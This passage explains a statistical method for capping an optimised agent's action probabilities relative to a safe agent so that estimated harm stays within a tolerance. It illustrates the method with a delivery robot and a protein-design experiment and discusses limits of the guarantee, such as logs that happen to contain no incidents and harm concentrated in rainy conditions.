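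For very rare harms, the cap depends almost entirely on the length of the record. If n deliveries contain no incident, the 95 per cent upper limit on the courier's rate is about 3/n, so the cap is about hn/3, however careful the courier is. A company that tolerates one serious accident in a million deliveries would need 3 million accident-free deliveries to justify copying the courier, and 30 million to justify a cap of 10. A fitted model might give a much lower estimate of the accident rate from less data, but that estimate would come largely from the model's assumptions.

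The full method of Prinster and colleagues starts with a safe agent and an optimised one. It caps the optimised agent's probability for each action at c times the safe agent's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It estimates the resulting harm by weighting each harmful record from the safe agent by the new density ratio, and raises c step by step until the estimate, including the imaginary record, would exceed the tolerance. Rescaling can raise the ratio above c. For the β = 0.5 delivery robot, a cap of c = 5 gives a final ratio of 6.4 for the pedestrian zone, so the robot would use the zone in 0.64 per cent of deliveries.

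In one experiment, a model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task where some sequences are impossible to make. Without a limit, soon more than 80 per cent of its proposals were impossible. The method controlled the rate of impossible proposals, and moderate limits slightly improved the best design found because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The guarantee holds on average over possible logs and situations. About 5 per cent of logs with 3,000 deliveries would by chance contain no trip through the zone. For those logs, the simplified rule would allow a ratio of 15, and the robot could use the zone in 1.5 per cent of deliveries, three times the tolerance. The harm may also be concentrated in certain situations. If one delivery in ten takes place in the rain, a robot could meet the 0.5 per cent limit overall while using the zone in 5 per cent of rainy deliveries and no dry ones.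 If rain then became more common, the robot would exceed the limit, and the company would have to recalculate the cap with new records.
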